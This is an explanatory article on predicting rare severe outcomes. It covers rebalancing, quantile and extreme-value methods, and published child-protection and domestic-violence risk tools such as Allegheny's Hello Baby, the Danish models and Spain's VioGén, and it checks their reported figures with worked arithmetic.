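Many agencies predict a yes-or-no outcome, which makes the effect of rebalancing easy to calculate. Suppose the county keeps all 20 severe cases and a random 20 of the other 9,980 reports, so that half of its training cases are severe. This multiplies the odds of a severe outcome in the training data by 9,980 ÷ 20 = 499 for every kind of family.

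The county's calibrated model gave its top 500 families a probability of 1.6% and the other 9,500 a probability of 0.13%. Rebalancing raises these to about 89% and 39%. Across the county, the new probabilities add up to roughly 4,120 severe cases a year instead of 20. The order of the families hasn't changed, so the same 500 get priority.

Experimental results match the arithmetic. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with logistic regression, using simulations and data on ovarian tumours. Models trained with each of the three methods greatly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome, and none of the methods improved the AUC. The methods improved the balance between cases caught and false alarms at the usual 50% cutoff, but lowering the cutoff of an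 uncorrected model worked about as well.

A developer can often repair the probabilities afterwards. For logistic regression, King and Zeng give a correction that subtracts

ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (s ÷ (1 − s))]

from the constant b₀, where τ is the true share of severe cases and s is their share in the rebalanced data. For the county this is ln 499, or about 6.2. Invented cases and more complicated models need a different repair. The developer can fit a new curve from the model's scores to observed rates, using data that nobody has rebalanced. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested such repairs in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* and found that they didn't always work. In their simulations, models trained on untouched data were always at least as well calibrated as rebalanced ones.

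Even a perfect correction of this kind restores only the probabilities. The county has still thrown away 9,960 ordinary reports, and with so few left, the model's weights will be much less reliable.

Rebalancing can improve the ranking when the formula is too simple. Suppose risk rises with the number of earlier reports for most families, but is also high for newborns with no reports. A weighted sum based only on the number of reports can't describe both patterns, and giving severe cases extra weight may make it fit the newborns better if many of their cases are severe. A separate input for newborns would be better because it would fix the problem without distorting the probabilities.

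### Predicting a high percentile

Quantile regression leaves the data alone and asks a different question. Instead of the average outcome, it predicts a chosen percentile, such as the score that 95% of similar families will not exceed. It does this with the pinball loss. For a quantile τ (0.95 for the 95th percentile) and a prediction q, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is at or above the prediction
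- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

At the 95th percentile, a prediction that is one point too low has a loss of 0.95, while one that is one point too high has a loss of 0.05. For the ten families, predicting 10 gives a total loss of 0.95 × 40 = 38, and predicting 50 gives 9 × 0.05 × 40 = 18. The best prediction is 50. At the 80th percentile, the best prediction would be 10, because nine of the ten families score 10 or less.

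Ranking families by a high percentile can give a different order from ranking them by the mean. Suppose all families with one kind of record score 20, while those with another kind score 10 nine times out of ten and 50 otherwise, for an average of 14. A model of the mean ranks the first group higher, but a model of the 95th percentile ranks the second group higher, at 50 against 20. The percentile ranking is better if the agency mainly wants to prevent severe harm.

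However, the rarer severe cases are, the higher the percentile has to be. Even among the county's top 500 families, only 1.6% are severe cases, so the 95th percentile for that group could be an ordinary score. The county would need something like the 99th percentile, and hundreds of similar families to estimate it. A percentile also doesn't distinguish between risks above a certain level. A family with a 6% chance of scoring 50 and one with a 60% chance have the same 95th percentile if 50 is the highest possible score. If the county already knows which outcomes it considers severe, predicting their probability directly is probably simpler and more informative.

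### Modelling how bad the worst cases get

Extreme value models describe outcomes above a high threshold u. For many kinds of data, the amount by which outcomes exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of the excess, and ξ sets how slowly the chance of very large values falls. If ξ is negative, the outcomes have an upper limit. If it's positive, there is no limit, and a larger ξ means more extreme outcomes. An analyst picks the threshold, estimates σ and ξ from the cases above it, and multiplies by the number of cases expected to exceed the threshold.

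Suppose another county has a harm scale with no upper limit, and 200 reports a year score above 30. If σ is 8 and ξ is 0.1, about 21 reports a year should score above 50 and 1.6 above 80. The model can give the second figure even if no report has yet scored above 80. But if the true ξ is 0.3, the expected number above 80 is 5.9, nearly four times as many. Estimates this far into the tail depend heavily on ξ, which is hard to measure with a few hundred cases.

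An extreme value model would suit a fund like the German risk pool, which has to budget for very expensive patients without knowing who they will be. It's much less useful to a hotline worker, because in its basic form it predicts how many outcomes will be extreme, and by how much, but not which families will have them. An analyst can let σ and ξ depend on a family's records, but then has to estimate that relationship from the few cases above the threshold. When the outcome is whether a child died, there is no excess to model, because the outcome is only yes or no.

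### Training on the worst losses or the worst-off group

Another approach minimises the average of only the largest losses. If the developer cares about the worst share α of cases, the computer minimises

c + (1/α) × average of max(0, fᵢ − c)

where fᵢ is the loss on case i. It adjusts c along with the model's weights, and c ends up at the cutoff between the worst share and the rest. For the ten families with squared error, the best prediction is 14 when α is 100%, 18 when it's 50% and 30 when it's 10%. Like a positive tilt in tilted empirical risk minimisation, this can't distinguish severe cases from typing errors.

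Developers can avoid some of this by defining groups in advance and minimising the average loss of whichever group does worst. After each training step, the computer multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The group with the highest loss therefore gains influence until its loss falls.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) tried this on one language task and two image tasks. At first it didn't help, because large networks can fit all their training data almost perfectly, which leaves little error to reduce in any group. When they also limited how closely the networks could fit the data, accuracy for the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points, and average accuracy stayed high.

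The results depend heavily on how the groups are defined. If the county defines a group as "severe cases", it's weighting by outcome again, and its predictions will be too high. If it defines groups by what the worker knows at the time of the call, such as newborns or families with no earlier reports, the method can correct a model that fits those families poorly without inflating everyone's predicted risk. A flexible model may improve predictions for one group without making them worse for the others, while a simple formula has to compromise between groups. The method can also put extra weight on a group whose outcomes are just hard to predict, and no amount of weight will reduce that group's loss.

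### The best test so far: record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters have far more data on extremes than any public agency does, and researchers have tested their models in unusual detail. The AI models that Biegert and colleagues tested missed record heat more often than the physics-based model did, mostly because of calibration. Could better calibration or different training remove the difference?

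*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares the models by their potential accuracy, meaning how good their forecasts could be after ideal recalibration. The AI models did better on record-breaking events, and one of them, GraphCast, beat the physics-based model for every weather variable, type of record and forecast length tested. The researchers also mapped which model best predicted when the weather would exceed its historical 99th percentile. The AI model FuXi was best at 28.2% of locations, GraphCast at 26.3% and the physics-based model at 19.3%. So the AI models had learned about extremes despite being trained on average error, although that training had made their raw forecasts too moderate.

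Newer AI models produce a set of possible forecasts instead of a single one, so they don't have to compromise between ordinary and extreme weather. For the ten families, a single forecast of 10, 14 or 50 is badly wrong for at least one family. A forecast that gives a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 50 is right about the group as a whole. Its average loss is 3.6 on the continuous ranked probability score with every threshold weighted equally, compared with 4.0 for a single forecast of 10 and 7.2 for one of 14.

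In weather, this closes the gap and more. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compares two such AI models with the physics-based forecasts of the same kind. These run the simulation many times from slightly different starting points. The table gives the share of record heat events that were hotter than every forecast in the set:

| Forecasts | Records hotter than every forecast |
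|---|---|
| Physics-based (IFS) | 39–45% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected (EMOS) | 9–16% |

This table alone wouldn't prove much, because counting only the records that happened favours forecasts with a wide spread. But the AI models also did better on scores based on the full range of probabilities.

The last row, EMOS, matters most for a public agency. EMOS is a regression that adjusts the average and spread of the physics-based forecasts to match past weather. It did about as well on this measure as the AI models, without any new simulation or neural network. A weather service can fit such a correction to daily observations from thousands of places, but the county would have only about 20 severe cases a year to fit its own. If the correction only rescaled the county's existing scores, the county would still find the same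 8 of those cases.

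## What have child protection models found and missed?

A county with 20 severe cases a year has very few examples for training a model. Some developers train on past deaths and severe injuries anyway. Others train on a proxy outcome, usually a child's removal from home, and then check whether the families with high scores also have more deaths. Illinois bought a tool designed to identify fatal cases directly and soon dropped it. Allegheny County trains its model for newborns on removals, and its published results are good for removals and much weaker for deaths.

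### Nine deaths in Florida

The Illinois tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, began in Hillsborough County, Florida, where nine children, all under three, died of maltreatment between 2009 and 2011. The state handed the county's child protection work to Eckerd, a non-profit now called Eckerd Connects. *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse* (Lindert, 2016), testimony to Congress by Eckerd's quality director, describes what Eckerd did next.

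Staff read the files on the nine deaths and then all 1,500 open cases in the county. The fatal cases tended to share several features, including a child under three, an unmarried partner in the home, a family history of abuse, and drug use. Mindshare Technology, a software company, used the state's historical records to build a model that flagged similar cases as they came in. Eckerd's reviewers then read each flagged file and looked for weaknesses in the casework, such as a poor safety plan. If they found one, they met the caseworker and supervisor the same day.

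Lindert told Congress that no child in the population Eckerd served died of maltreatment in the three years after the programme began. It's hard to know how much of that was due to the model. Eckerd came to Hillsborough because no other county in the state had seen so many deaths in so short a time, and an unusually bad period is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one, through regression towards the mean. If the county's long-run average was two deaths every three years, there was a 14% chance of three years with no deaths by luck alone. Eckerd had also reread every open case and coached the staff, which might have helped without any model.

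### Thousands of high scores in Illinois

Illinois's version gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100. The state's computer system presented the score as the probability that the child would die or suffer serious injury within two years. The Chicago Tribune found that 4,100 children scored 90 or more and that 369 scored 100, according to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not ‘Predicting Much’*.

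These probabilities can't have been accurate. If they had been, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or been seriously injured within two years. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) counts 108 deaths in fiscal year 2017 among children in state care or in families with a case in the previous 12 months, including deaths from illness and accidents. Nearly all of the 3,690 would therefore have had to be children who were seriously injured.

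Several children who died had no high score. The Chronicle of Social Change names two, Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle. Both were under two years old, and the state had investigated reports about each of them several times. Beverly Walker, the director of the state's child welfare department, ended the $366,000 programme in late 2017. "Predictive analytics (wasn't) predicting any of the bad cases," she told the Tribune (quoted in Associated Press, 2017). Caseworkers had also complained that the alerts overwhelmed them, and a former director had awarded the contract without competition.

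Eckerd Connects replied that the state had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied, and that better data would have given different results. This is plausible for the two deaths. The Tribune found data-entry errors in both files, and the system hadn't linked either child to investigations of siblings or of other adults in the home. But a hotline tool has to work with the records an agency has, and a developer can test for missing links before anyone relies on the scores.

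The company also said that a score measured how closely a child matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, not how likely either outcome was. It said it had corrected the confusing wording on the state's system.

When an outcome is rare, a family can closely match the typical case and still be very unlikely to have that outcome. Suppose 16 of the invented county's 20 severe cases involve a child under three, an unmarried partner and drug use, and so do 1,984 other reports. All 2,000 families closely match the typical fatal case, but only 0.8% of them are severe cases. Giving each family a score of 99 would correctly reflect how closely it matches, but would be far too high as a probability of severe harm.

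To judge how well the model ranked children, we would need to know how many of the 4,100 later came to serious harm and what share of all the deaths had low scores. Neither the press reports nor Eckerd Connects gives these figures. Even a good model will miss some deaths, so a few misses don't prove that this one was useless. The company pointed out that the 4,100 were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had scored. If that 3% had included, say, a third of the deaths, the tool would have found severe cases at more than ten times the rate expected by chance, regardless of the number it displayed for each child.

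It might still have made little difference. According to the Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General, some families came to private agencies with a stated 99% probability that the child would die or suffer serious injury. The agencies' contracts didn't allow them to decline a case, and the department paid nothing extra for more help. After the first month, it funded only one visit a month. The inspector general thought that such scores, whether statistically sound or not, should have led someone to ask whether a judge needed to see the case. In a report excerpted in his testimony, Lindert had warned that a list of high-risk cases alone only lets an agency see the danger coming.

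A later evaluation, *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), tested the whole package of scores, file reviews and coaching across one state. Among children the model had flagged, it compared those whose caseworkers received the extra review with those who received the usual service. The odds of further severe maltreatment within 12 months were 1.05 times as high with the review as without it, which shows no sign of a benefit. The researchers suggest that a year may be too long for one improved investigation to have an effect. The result doesn't show whether the model ranked children well, because it measures only what happened after they were flagged.

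### A wider definition of severe harm

Developers can also predict outcomes other than deaths or removals. A study presented in 2019 used a random forest and the records of about 200,000 children whom a large north-eastern US city had investigated to predict "severe harm", a broad category that included 3.2% of the children within one year and 5.7% within two. The AUC was 0.8 for both periods and 0.75 for harm within six months, which affected 1.3%.

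The researchers compared the severe harm model with models that predicted another confirmed investigation of any kind, or a death. Those models had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.72. The researchers also reported that the severe harm model was better suited to predicting deaths than the model trained on deaths.

The wider category gives the model about 6,400 events to learn from (3.2% of 200,000 children). If the families in which a child dies resemble those in which a child is badly hurt, these extra events help the model more than training it only on deaths would. The wider category also avoids a fault of all-purpose outcomes, which can count a truant teenager and a beaten toddler as the same outcome. The result comes from one city, and the researchers say more work is needed to find out whether it holds elsewhere.

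### Hello Baby

Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme offers support to every family with a newborn and uses a model to decide which families to offer the most intensive support. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, built the model from records of 52,520 children born in the county between 2012 and 2015. It is a logistic regression with a lasso penalty that uses birth records and county files on child welfare, homelessness and criminal justice. It predicts whether the county will remove a child from home because of maltreatment before age three, which happened to about 1.8% of these children.

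The developers trained the model without data on children who had died, because those children could not later be removed from their homes. That makes sense for predicting removals, but it also means the model learned nothing from cases such as a parent killing a four-month-old.

The model's AUC was 0.93 on 13,155 children whom the developers had kept out of training. The county gives priority to the 5% of families with the highest scores. It later removed 20% of the children in that group, and they made up 54% of all removals. The model's precision for removals is therefore 20% and its sensitivity, or recall, is 54%. The paper's abstract and results table have these two labels reversed. A precision of 54% would mean about 356 removals among the roughly 658 children in the top 5%, but the whole test group had only about 240.

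These are strong results for an outcome this uncommon. The developers then checked the scores against events that the model wasn't trained to predict, including deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment. The rate of these was 5.54 times as high in the top 5% of scores as among everyone else.

A ratio like that can hide how many cases are outside the top group. The rate in the whole cohort was 1.77 per 1,000, or about 93 events. The top 5% was 2,626 children, which leaves 49,894. If the rate among those others is r, then

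2,626 × 5.54r + 49,894 × r = 93

and r is about 0.00144. That puts about 72 of the events among the children without priority and only 21 in the top 5%, a sensitivity of 23%. The same calculation works for the other outcomes in the paper:

| Event within three years of birth | In the whole cohort | In the top 5% | Share in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother spent a night in the county jail | 511 | 315 | 62% |
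| Mother died | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Mother used homelessness services | 395 | 173 | 44% |
| Child died or nearly died from violence, accident or maltreatment | 93 | 21 | 23% |
| Child died from any cause | 323 | 50 | 15% |

The model is much better at finding mothers who will go to jail or need a shelter than at finding children who will die. This isn't very surprising, because its inputs are largely records of contact with public agencies, and a family can be dangerous to a baby without having had much contact with them.

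The real figure, 21 of 93 events or about 23%, is well below the 40% of severe cases that the model catches in the invented county, which also gives priority to 5% of families. The real figure is uncertain because it rests on so few events, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 32%.

Other features of the check make the 23% hard to interpret. Vaithianathan and colleagues call the outcome maltreatment-related in their abstract, but their definition also includes accidents and other violence. The model may do better or worse on abuse alone. They also ran the check on the whole cohort, including the children used to train the model, who made up about three quarters of it. If a child nearly died and the county then removed the child, the model may have learned from that removal, which would make it look better at predicting near-deaths than it is. The lasso penalty limits this kind of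 overfitting, so the effect is probably small. The county also runs the model six weeks after birth, which is too late for any child who died before then.

The model's 23% is still higher than the share that the simple alternatives in the paper would reach. If the county had given the same number of places to randomly chosen families on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) or to teenage mothers, the rate of death or near-death among them would have been 2.8 to 3.3 times the rate among other families. Those places would have covered about 12 to 14 of the 93 events, so the model would reach about two more a year. The paper doesn't test a short rule based on the parents' earlier contact with child protection, which would be a tougher comparison.

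About 125 families get priority for each death or near-death in the group. That ratio seems acceptable for an offer of help that parents can refuse, but it would be much harder to defend for a compulsory investigation. The county also lets parents opt out of the scoring. The ratio doesn't show whether the help prevents any deaths, and Vaithianathan and colleagues call an evaluation the next step.

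### The Danish models

Danish researchers had even more reason to use a proxy, since only five children in Denmark died by homicide in 2019. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, used 173,044 referrals from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the authorities would remove the child within four months. The authorities did so in 3.6% of cases. The best model had an AUC of 0.87, and about three quarters of the removals were among the 20% of referrals with the highest scores. A logistic regression with only seven inputs, six of them about earlier referrals, services and removals, had an AUC of 0.82.

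The model also ranked children well when the authorities had no earlier contact with them, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 depending on how much data it could use. This is encouraging because a score based on history should be least informative for these families, but the result rests on only about 116 removals.

Rosholm and colleagues also looked for children whom caseworkers had missed. In 15.2% of the referrals where the authorities took no action during the four-month investigation, they stepped in during the following eight months. In the paper's detailed results, about 30% of the cases with later removals or support services had scores in the top 20%, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random. For later removals alone, which followed about 3% of the referrals, the share was more than 60%, but the paper's introduction gives that figure for all the cases where the authorities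 later stepped in. A later removal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, because something new may have happened in between.

Danish caseworkers don't use this model, but an earlier one, Decision Support, was tried on 208 cases in two municipalities in 2018 and 2019. For *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained Decision Support's formula through a freedom of information request and calculated its predictions for invented children.

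The formula is a weighted sum of nine inputs, and the child's age has the largest weight. Each year of age adds about 0.011 to the raw score, so 17 years add 0.19. A first report of physical or sexual abuse also adds about 0.19. A newborn reported as abused and a 17-year-old with no reports therefore get about the same score, 8 out of 10. A newborn whose parents have a reported drug or alcohol problem scores 6.

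In one real case from the trial, the model gave a two-year-old referred for suspected neglect a score of 1, the lowest possible. The social worker had rated the risk at 9 and kept that rating after seeing the model's score.

The choice of outcome probably caused this. Decision Support counted a child as maltreated if, within six months, the authorities placed the child away from home, received another severe report, or started a preventive measure, which could be as mild as practical help for the family. Danish authorities receive more reports about teenagers and place more of them in care, so a model that predicts those events will give teenagers higher scores. Decision Support may have predicted what the authorities would do fairly accurately. But the nine children who died in Hillsborough were all under three, and a tool that scores toddlers low because of their age is likely to miss children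 like them.

Some of the audit's other criticisms are weaker. Hansen and colleagues object that the developers standardised the inputs before splitting the data into training and test sets, which lets information leak between them. That is bad practice, but with about 120,000 reports it would hardly change the averages, so the effect on measured accuracy was probably tiny. Hansen and colleagues couldn't measure the effect because they had no access to the training data or the developers' evaluation. Their findings about age don't depend on that access, because they follow from the formula alone.

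The audit doesn't cover the 2024 model, which uses a different method and predicts only removals. Age is still that model's most influential input. Rosholm and colleagues say their main conclusions hold when they adjust the predictions for age.

### The English trial

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, built models with four English local authorities to predict eight outcomes, two chosen by each authority, and published the results in 2020. Most were escalations, such as a child becoming subject to a formal protection plan or entering care within a year. On average the models missed four out of five of the children who had the outcome, and six out of ten flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*.

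The researchers decided in advance that a model needed an average precision above 0.65 to count as a success. Average precision summarises a model's precision over all possible cutoffs, and for a random ranking it is about equal to the base rate. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) reports that none of the 24 models passed. Ten had an AUC above 0.65.

That standard was very demanding, because seven of the eight outcomes happened in only 2% to 7% of cases. The Danish model scored 0.23 on nearly the same measure, and Rosholm and colleagues called scores in that range considerable for an outcome that occurred in 3.35% of cases. The datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but the Danish model would have failed the English test by a wide margin.

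The English models were also better than headlines made them look. Suppose 50 of 1,000 children have the outcome. A model that misses four in five of them, and is wrong in six of every ten flags, would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly. Picking 25 at random would find one or two. So CYP Now's advice to consider whether predictions are "really any better than guessing" seems too harsh. But the model would miss 40 of the 50 children, and the researchers worried that a low score could discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern.

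Differences in testing may explain part of the gap between England and the other two places. Some of the English models used only older data to predict later cases, as a working tool would have to. The Danish and Allegheny developers split their records at random within the same years, which is an easier test. Michael Sanders, who ran the centre, told Community Care that changes in staff and practice probably made the written records less reliable for prediction. The English authorities were also small compared with Denmark, and just over half of the models might have improved with more cases.

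Of the 129 social workers the researchers polled, 34% said that nobody should use such tools at all, and only 26% supported the most popular use, identifying families for early help. Hackney, a London council, had already dropped a commercial system in 2019 because it didn't bring the expected benefits.

### Is removal a good stand-in for harm?

The developers' main argument for a proxy is that deaths and near-deaths are too rare to train on. Vaithianathan and colleagues make this argument, but say these cases are the best available check on a model trained on something else. They chose removal from home over a report or an agency's own finding of abuse because removal also involves a court. Rosholm and colleagues say removal tends to follow the most serious maltreatment. They tested their scores against 20 other outcomes. For example, the odds of being the victim of a crime in 2018 were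 about six times as high for children with the top scores as for those with the lowest. The pattern was similar among children for whom the authorities had done nothing, so it isn't just an effect of removal.

This is good evidence that the scores measure something real about children's lives, but weaker evidence about severe abuse. In the Hello Baby figures, the top group included 54% of removals but 23% of deaths and near-deaths.

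One objection to using a proxy is that it can measure groups differently even when the model predicts it well. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used American health model that predicted patients' costs as a substitute for their needs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. In child protection, Hansen and colleagues found that Danish municipalities with more poverty started more preventive measures. Wealthy families can buy similar help privately, so they may never appear in the data.

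Another objection is that the agency's decisions help create the outcome the model predicts. If a high score makes a caseworker more likely to remove a child, the removal then counts as a correct prediction. Rosholm and colleagues acknowledge that their model could seem to improve each time they retrained it, without getting better at detecting maltreatment.

An agency's past help can also make a model underestimate the risk children would face without it. Suppose 100 families have the same records, and 10 of their children would suffer serious harm if the agency did nothing. In the past the agency helped 80 of these families, which cut their risk from 10% to 2%. The records will show about 3.6 cases of harm (20 × 10% + 80 × 2%), and the model will predict a risk of 3.6%. It will rank these families below a group that the agency never helped and whose risk is 5%, so the families who benefit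 most from help would lose priority.

Zhang and Coston describe a way to correct this, which is to train only on cases where the agency did nothing:

expected outcome without help = average recorded outcome among families with the same records who got no help

This is valid if the records include everything that affected both the agency's decision and the outcome, and if the agency left at least some families of every kind without help. Both conditions are harder to meet in severe cases. A screener often acts on something the caller said that isn't in the database, and agencies almost never ignore the most alarming reports, so the records may include no families with such reports who went without help.

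Developers who ask a language model to build the predictor could easily overlook the effect of past decisions on outcomes. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on this kind of task. When the request for a child welfare model gave no guidance, none of the programs from the six older models corrected for past decisions, and 23% of those from the five newer models did. In 57% of the newer models' responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct for it. When the request plainly described how decisions affect outcomes, the newer models' programs nearly always made the correction.

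Most published work doesn't give outsiders enough information to judge the models. *Beware the algorithm* (Burke, Knowles and Ashworth, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of prediction in children's social care. Most of the models were opaque, with limited information about their error rates, and the studies rarely examined how false alarms harm families. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (National Children's Advocacy Center, 2026) summarises a 2025 review by Bull, Kisely, Betts and Hu, which used a standard checklist to rate the risk of bias in 11 studies and found it high or unclear in all of them. *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare* (Keddell, 2026) describes a debate between promoters who claim greater accuracy and critics who argue that scores based on past data entrench social bias. Both could be right, since a model can be more accurate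 than the current screeners on average and still repeat the errors in their records.

### Language models that read case notes

The facts that distinguish a severe case often appear only in a caseworker's notes. Agencies can now use language models to analyze these notes in large numbers, and can keep them confidential by using a model small enough to run on their own computers.

In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) used an open model with 20 billion parameters to search a Midwestern state's investigation reports and identify which drugs a family's problems involved. A human reviewer checked 100 of the model's positive results for each of seven drug types. All were correct for alcohol and opioids, 99% for cannabis and stimulants, and 92% for sedatives. The model could add some of the detail that a yes-or-no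 question about drug use leaves out, though it doesn't show how often anyone uses the drug.

The model did poorly on the two rarest drug types, with precision of 56% for hallucinogens and 35% for inhalants. In one report, "acid" meant a solvent used to prepare crack cocaine, but the model classified it as LSD. Paint, gas and cleaning products often appear in descriptions of unsafe homes, so false positives outnumbered the few real cases of inhalant abuse. Perron and colleagues advise leaving both types out of any analysis that needs high precision. Their search for missed cases covered only 100 reports in which the model had found no drug problem, so it provides little evidence about sensitivity for the rare types.

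In a Canadian test, a language model did worse on more complicated cases. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used a small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to judge whether each of about 6,000 case notes showed progress on the family's service plan. They compared its answers with a researcher's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for cases that lasted less than five months, 0.40 for those lasting about eight to thirteen months and 0.47 for longer ones. In the longer cases, new troubles that the plan hadn't covered often arose, such as a parent's arrest, and the model tended to count notes about them as progress on the plan. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and this version is small, so a current model would probably do better. Some notes were hard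 even for the researcher, who had to consult colleagues at the agency.

Moon and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that such tools could help workers notice rare but severe abuse, which averages tend to obscure. Wilkins and Bennett came closest to directly comparing a model's judgement with social workers' in a 2025 study, also summarised by the National Children's Advocacy Center. They gave 12 real referrals to ChatGPT and 581 social workers and asked what would happen next. ChatGPT's predicted probabilities were more accurate than the average social worker's on 11 of the 12, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Twelve referrals are far too few to test how well anyone predicts an outcome that follows one report in 500.

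## Do risk tools for domestic violence and suicide miss the worst cases too?

Developers of child protection models mostly test them against removals, but for domestic violence and suicide, outsiders have compared risk ratings with deaths. In the main Spanish figures on domestic violence and in the largest recent review on suicide, slightly more than half of the people who died had a low rating.

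### How Spain turns a questionnaire into protection

Since 2007, Spain's interior ministry has run VioGén, a national system for cases of violence against women by current or former partners. After a report, a police officer interviews the woman, checks other sources and fills in a form. In 2022 the form had 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether the woman had told him she wanted to leave. A formula combines the answers and gives extra weight to some, such as signs of jealousy or suicidal behaviour in the man. The ministry has refused to let outsiders audit the formula, according to a New York Times investigation that ran in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

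The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The formula assigns one of four levels, and each level adds measures to those below it:

| Level | Protection for the woman | Control of the man | Next routine assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, visits or phone calls | Request to hand over any licensed guns | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
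| Medium | Occasional patrols at home, work and the children's school; escort to court if needed | Periodic checks that he obeys court orders | Within 30 days |
| High | Discussion of moving elsewhere if police haven't found him | Frequent surveillance; request for a tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent guard in person | Intensive surveillance | Within 72 hours |

The formula doesn't use machine learning, and its cutoffs don't change as new cases come in. Officers can raise the risk level it gives but can't lower it.

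A second alarm, specifically for killings, goes off when the answers include certain combinations that make very serious or lethal violence more likely. The system then marks the case as one of "special relevance" and sends the judge and prosecutor a notice recommending further assessment. In these cases, if the risk is medium or high, police must wait at least seven days before their first reassessment, so that the level doesn't drop while the woman is still in danger.

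Very few women get the most intensive protection. In November 2026 VioGén had almost 107,000 active cases, just over a thousand of them at high or extreme risk, according to DiarioSabemos' *Más de 100.000 mujeres viven bajo amenaza de la violencia machista* (2026).

### The women who were killed

Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and he stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

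The ministry wouldn't disclose the ratings of all the women killed after an assessment, so the Times used reports from a judicial agency that gave ratings for 98 of them. Of these, 55 (56%) were rated low risk or "negligible", a fifth level that existed at the time.

That result is bad, but better than chance. About 83% of active cases in 2024 had one of the two lowest ratings, so random ratings would have put about 83% of the deaths there too. The ministry counted 247 killings among 814,000 women assessed since 2007. If the 98 deaths are typical and the share of low ratings has been stable, partners killed roughly 1 in 4,900 of the women with low or negligible ratings and 1 in 1,300 of the rest. The ratings therefore distinguish more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, but most of the deaths are still in the lower group because it contains most of the cases.

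VioGén also can't help women whose abuse nobody has reported to the police. The 247 were a quarter of the 990 women killed by partners or former partners over the same period. If 44% of the 247 had a rating of medium or above, the system gave a warning in only about 11% of all 990 killings.

The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. Those are reasonable grounds for excluding some cases, but they don't apply to Hemid or to Eva Jaular, who was rated low risk before her former boyfriend killed her and their baby in 2021. Six weeks before the killings, he had stuck a knife into the sofa cushion beside her and said "look how well it sticks".

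### What the ministry changed

The ministry introduced a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and its protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The protocol abolished the "negligible" risk level. The Ministerio del Interior explains that the name didn't fit because serious assaults sometimes followed in cases rated at that level.

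Merging the two lowest levels makes the label less misleading, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a patrol. Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, says three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 had a low rating, and it has asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires. Four deaths are too few to judge the new version, but they don't suggest the problem has gone away.

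The rule against lowering a rating probably matters more. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her. Her risk was rated negligible, and a judge cited that rating when refusing a restraining order. Her husband killed her about a month later. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 court judgment on what is apparently the same case, where the formula had rated the risk as low and officers reduced it to negligible without further enquiries.

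The protocol also now requires police to supervise some cases for at least three more months before closing them, including any rated medium or higher in the previous three months.

### Britain's DASH questionnaire

British police, social services and health workers have used a 27-question checklist called DASH since 2009. Victims graded "high" risk get specialist, intensive support. The BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* reports two studies of its accuracy. In a 2020 study of Greater Manchester Police data, almost nine in ten repeat cases of violence involved victims whom officers had graded standard or medium risk. In a 2022 study, 96% of the victims whom researchers judged in retrospect to be at high risk had been graded standard or medium.

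These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many victims were graded high risk. If officers gave that grade to 10% of victims at random, they would miss 90% of repeat cases, and if they gave it to 4%, they would miss 96%. A policy paper from the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics reports that some forces graded fewer than 10% of cases high and others more than 80%. Real danger can't vary that much between forces, so officers must be applying the checklist very differently. Both studies concern repeat violence or overall risk, so neither shows how many of the victims who died had been graded below high.

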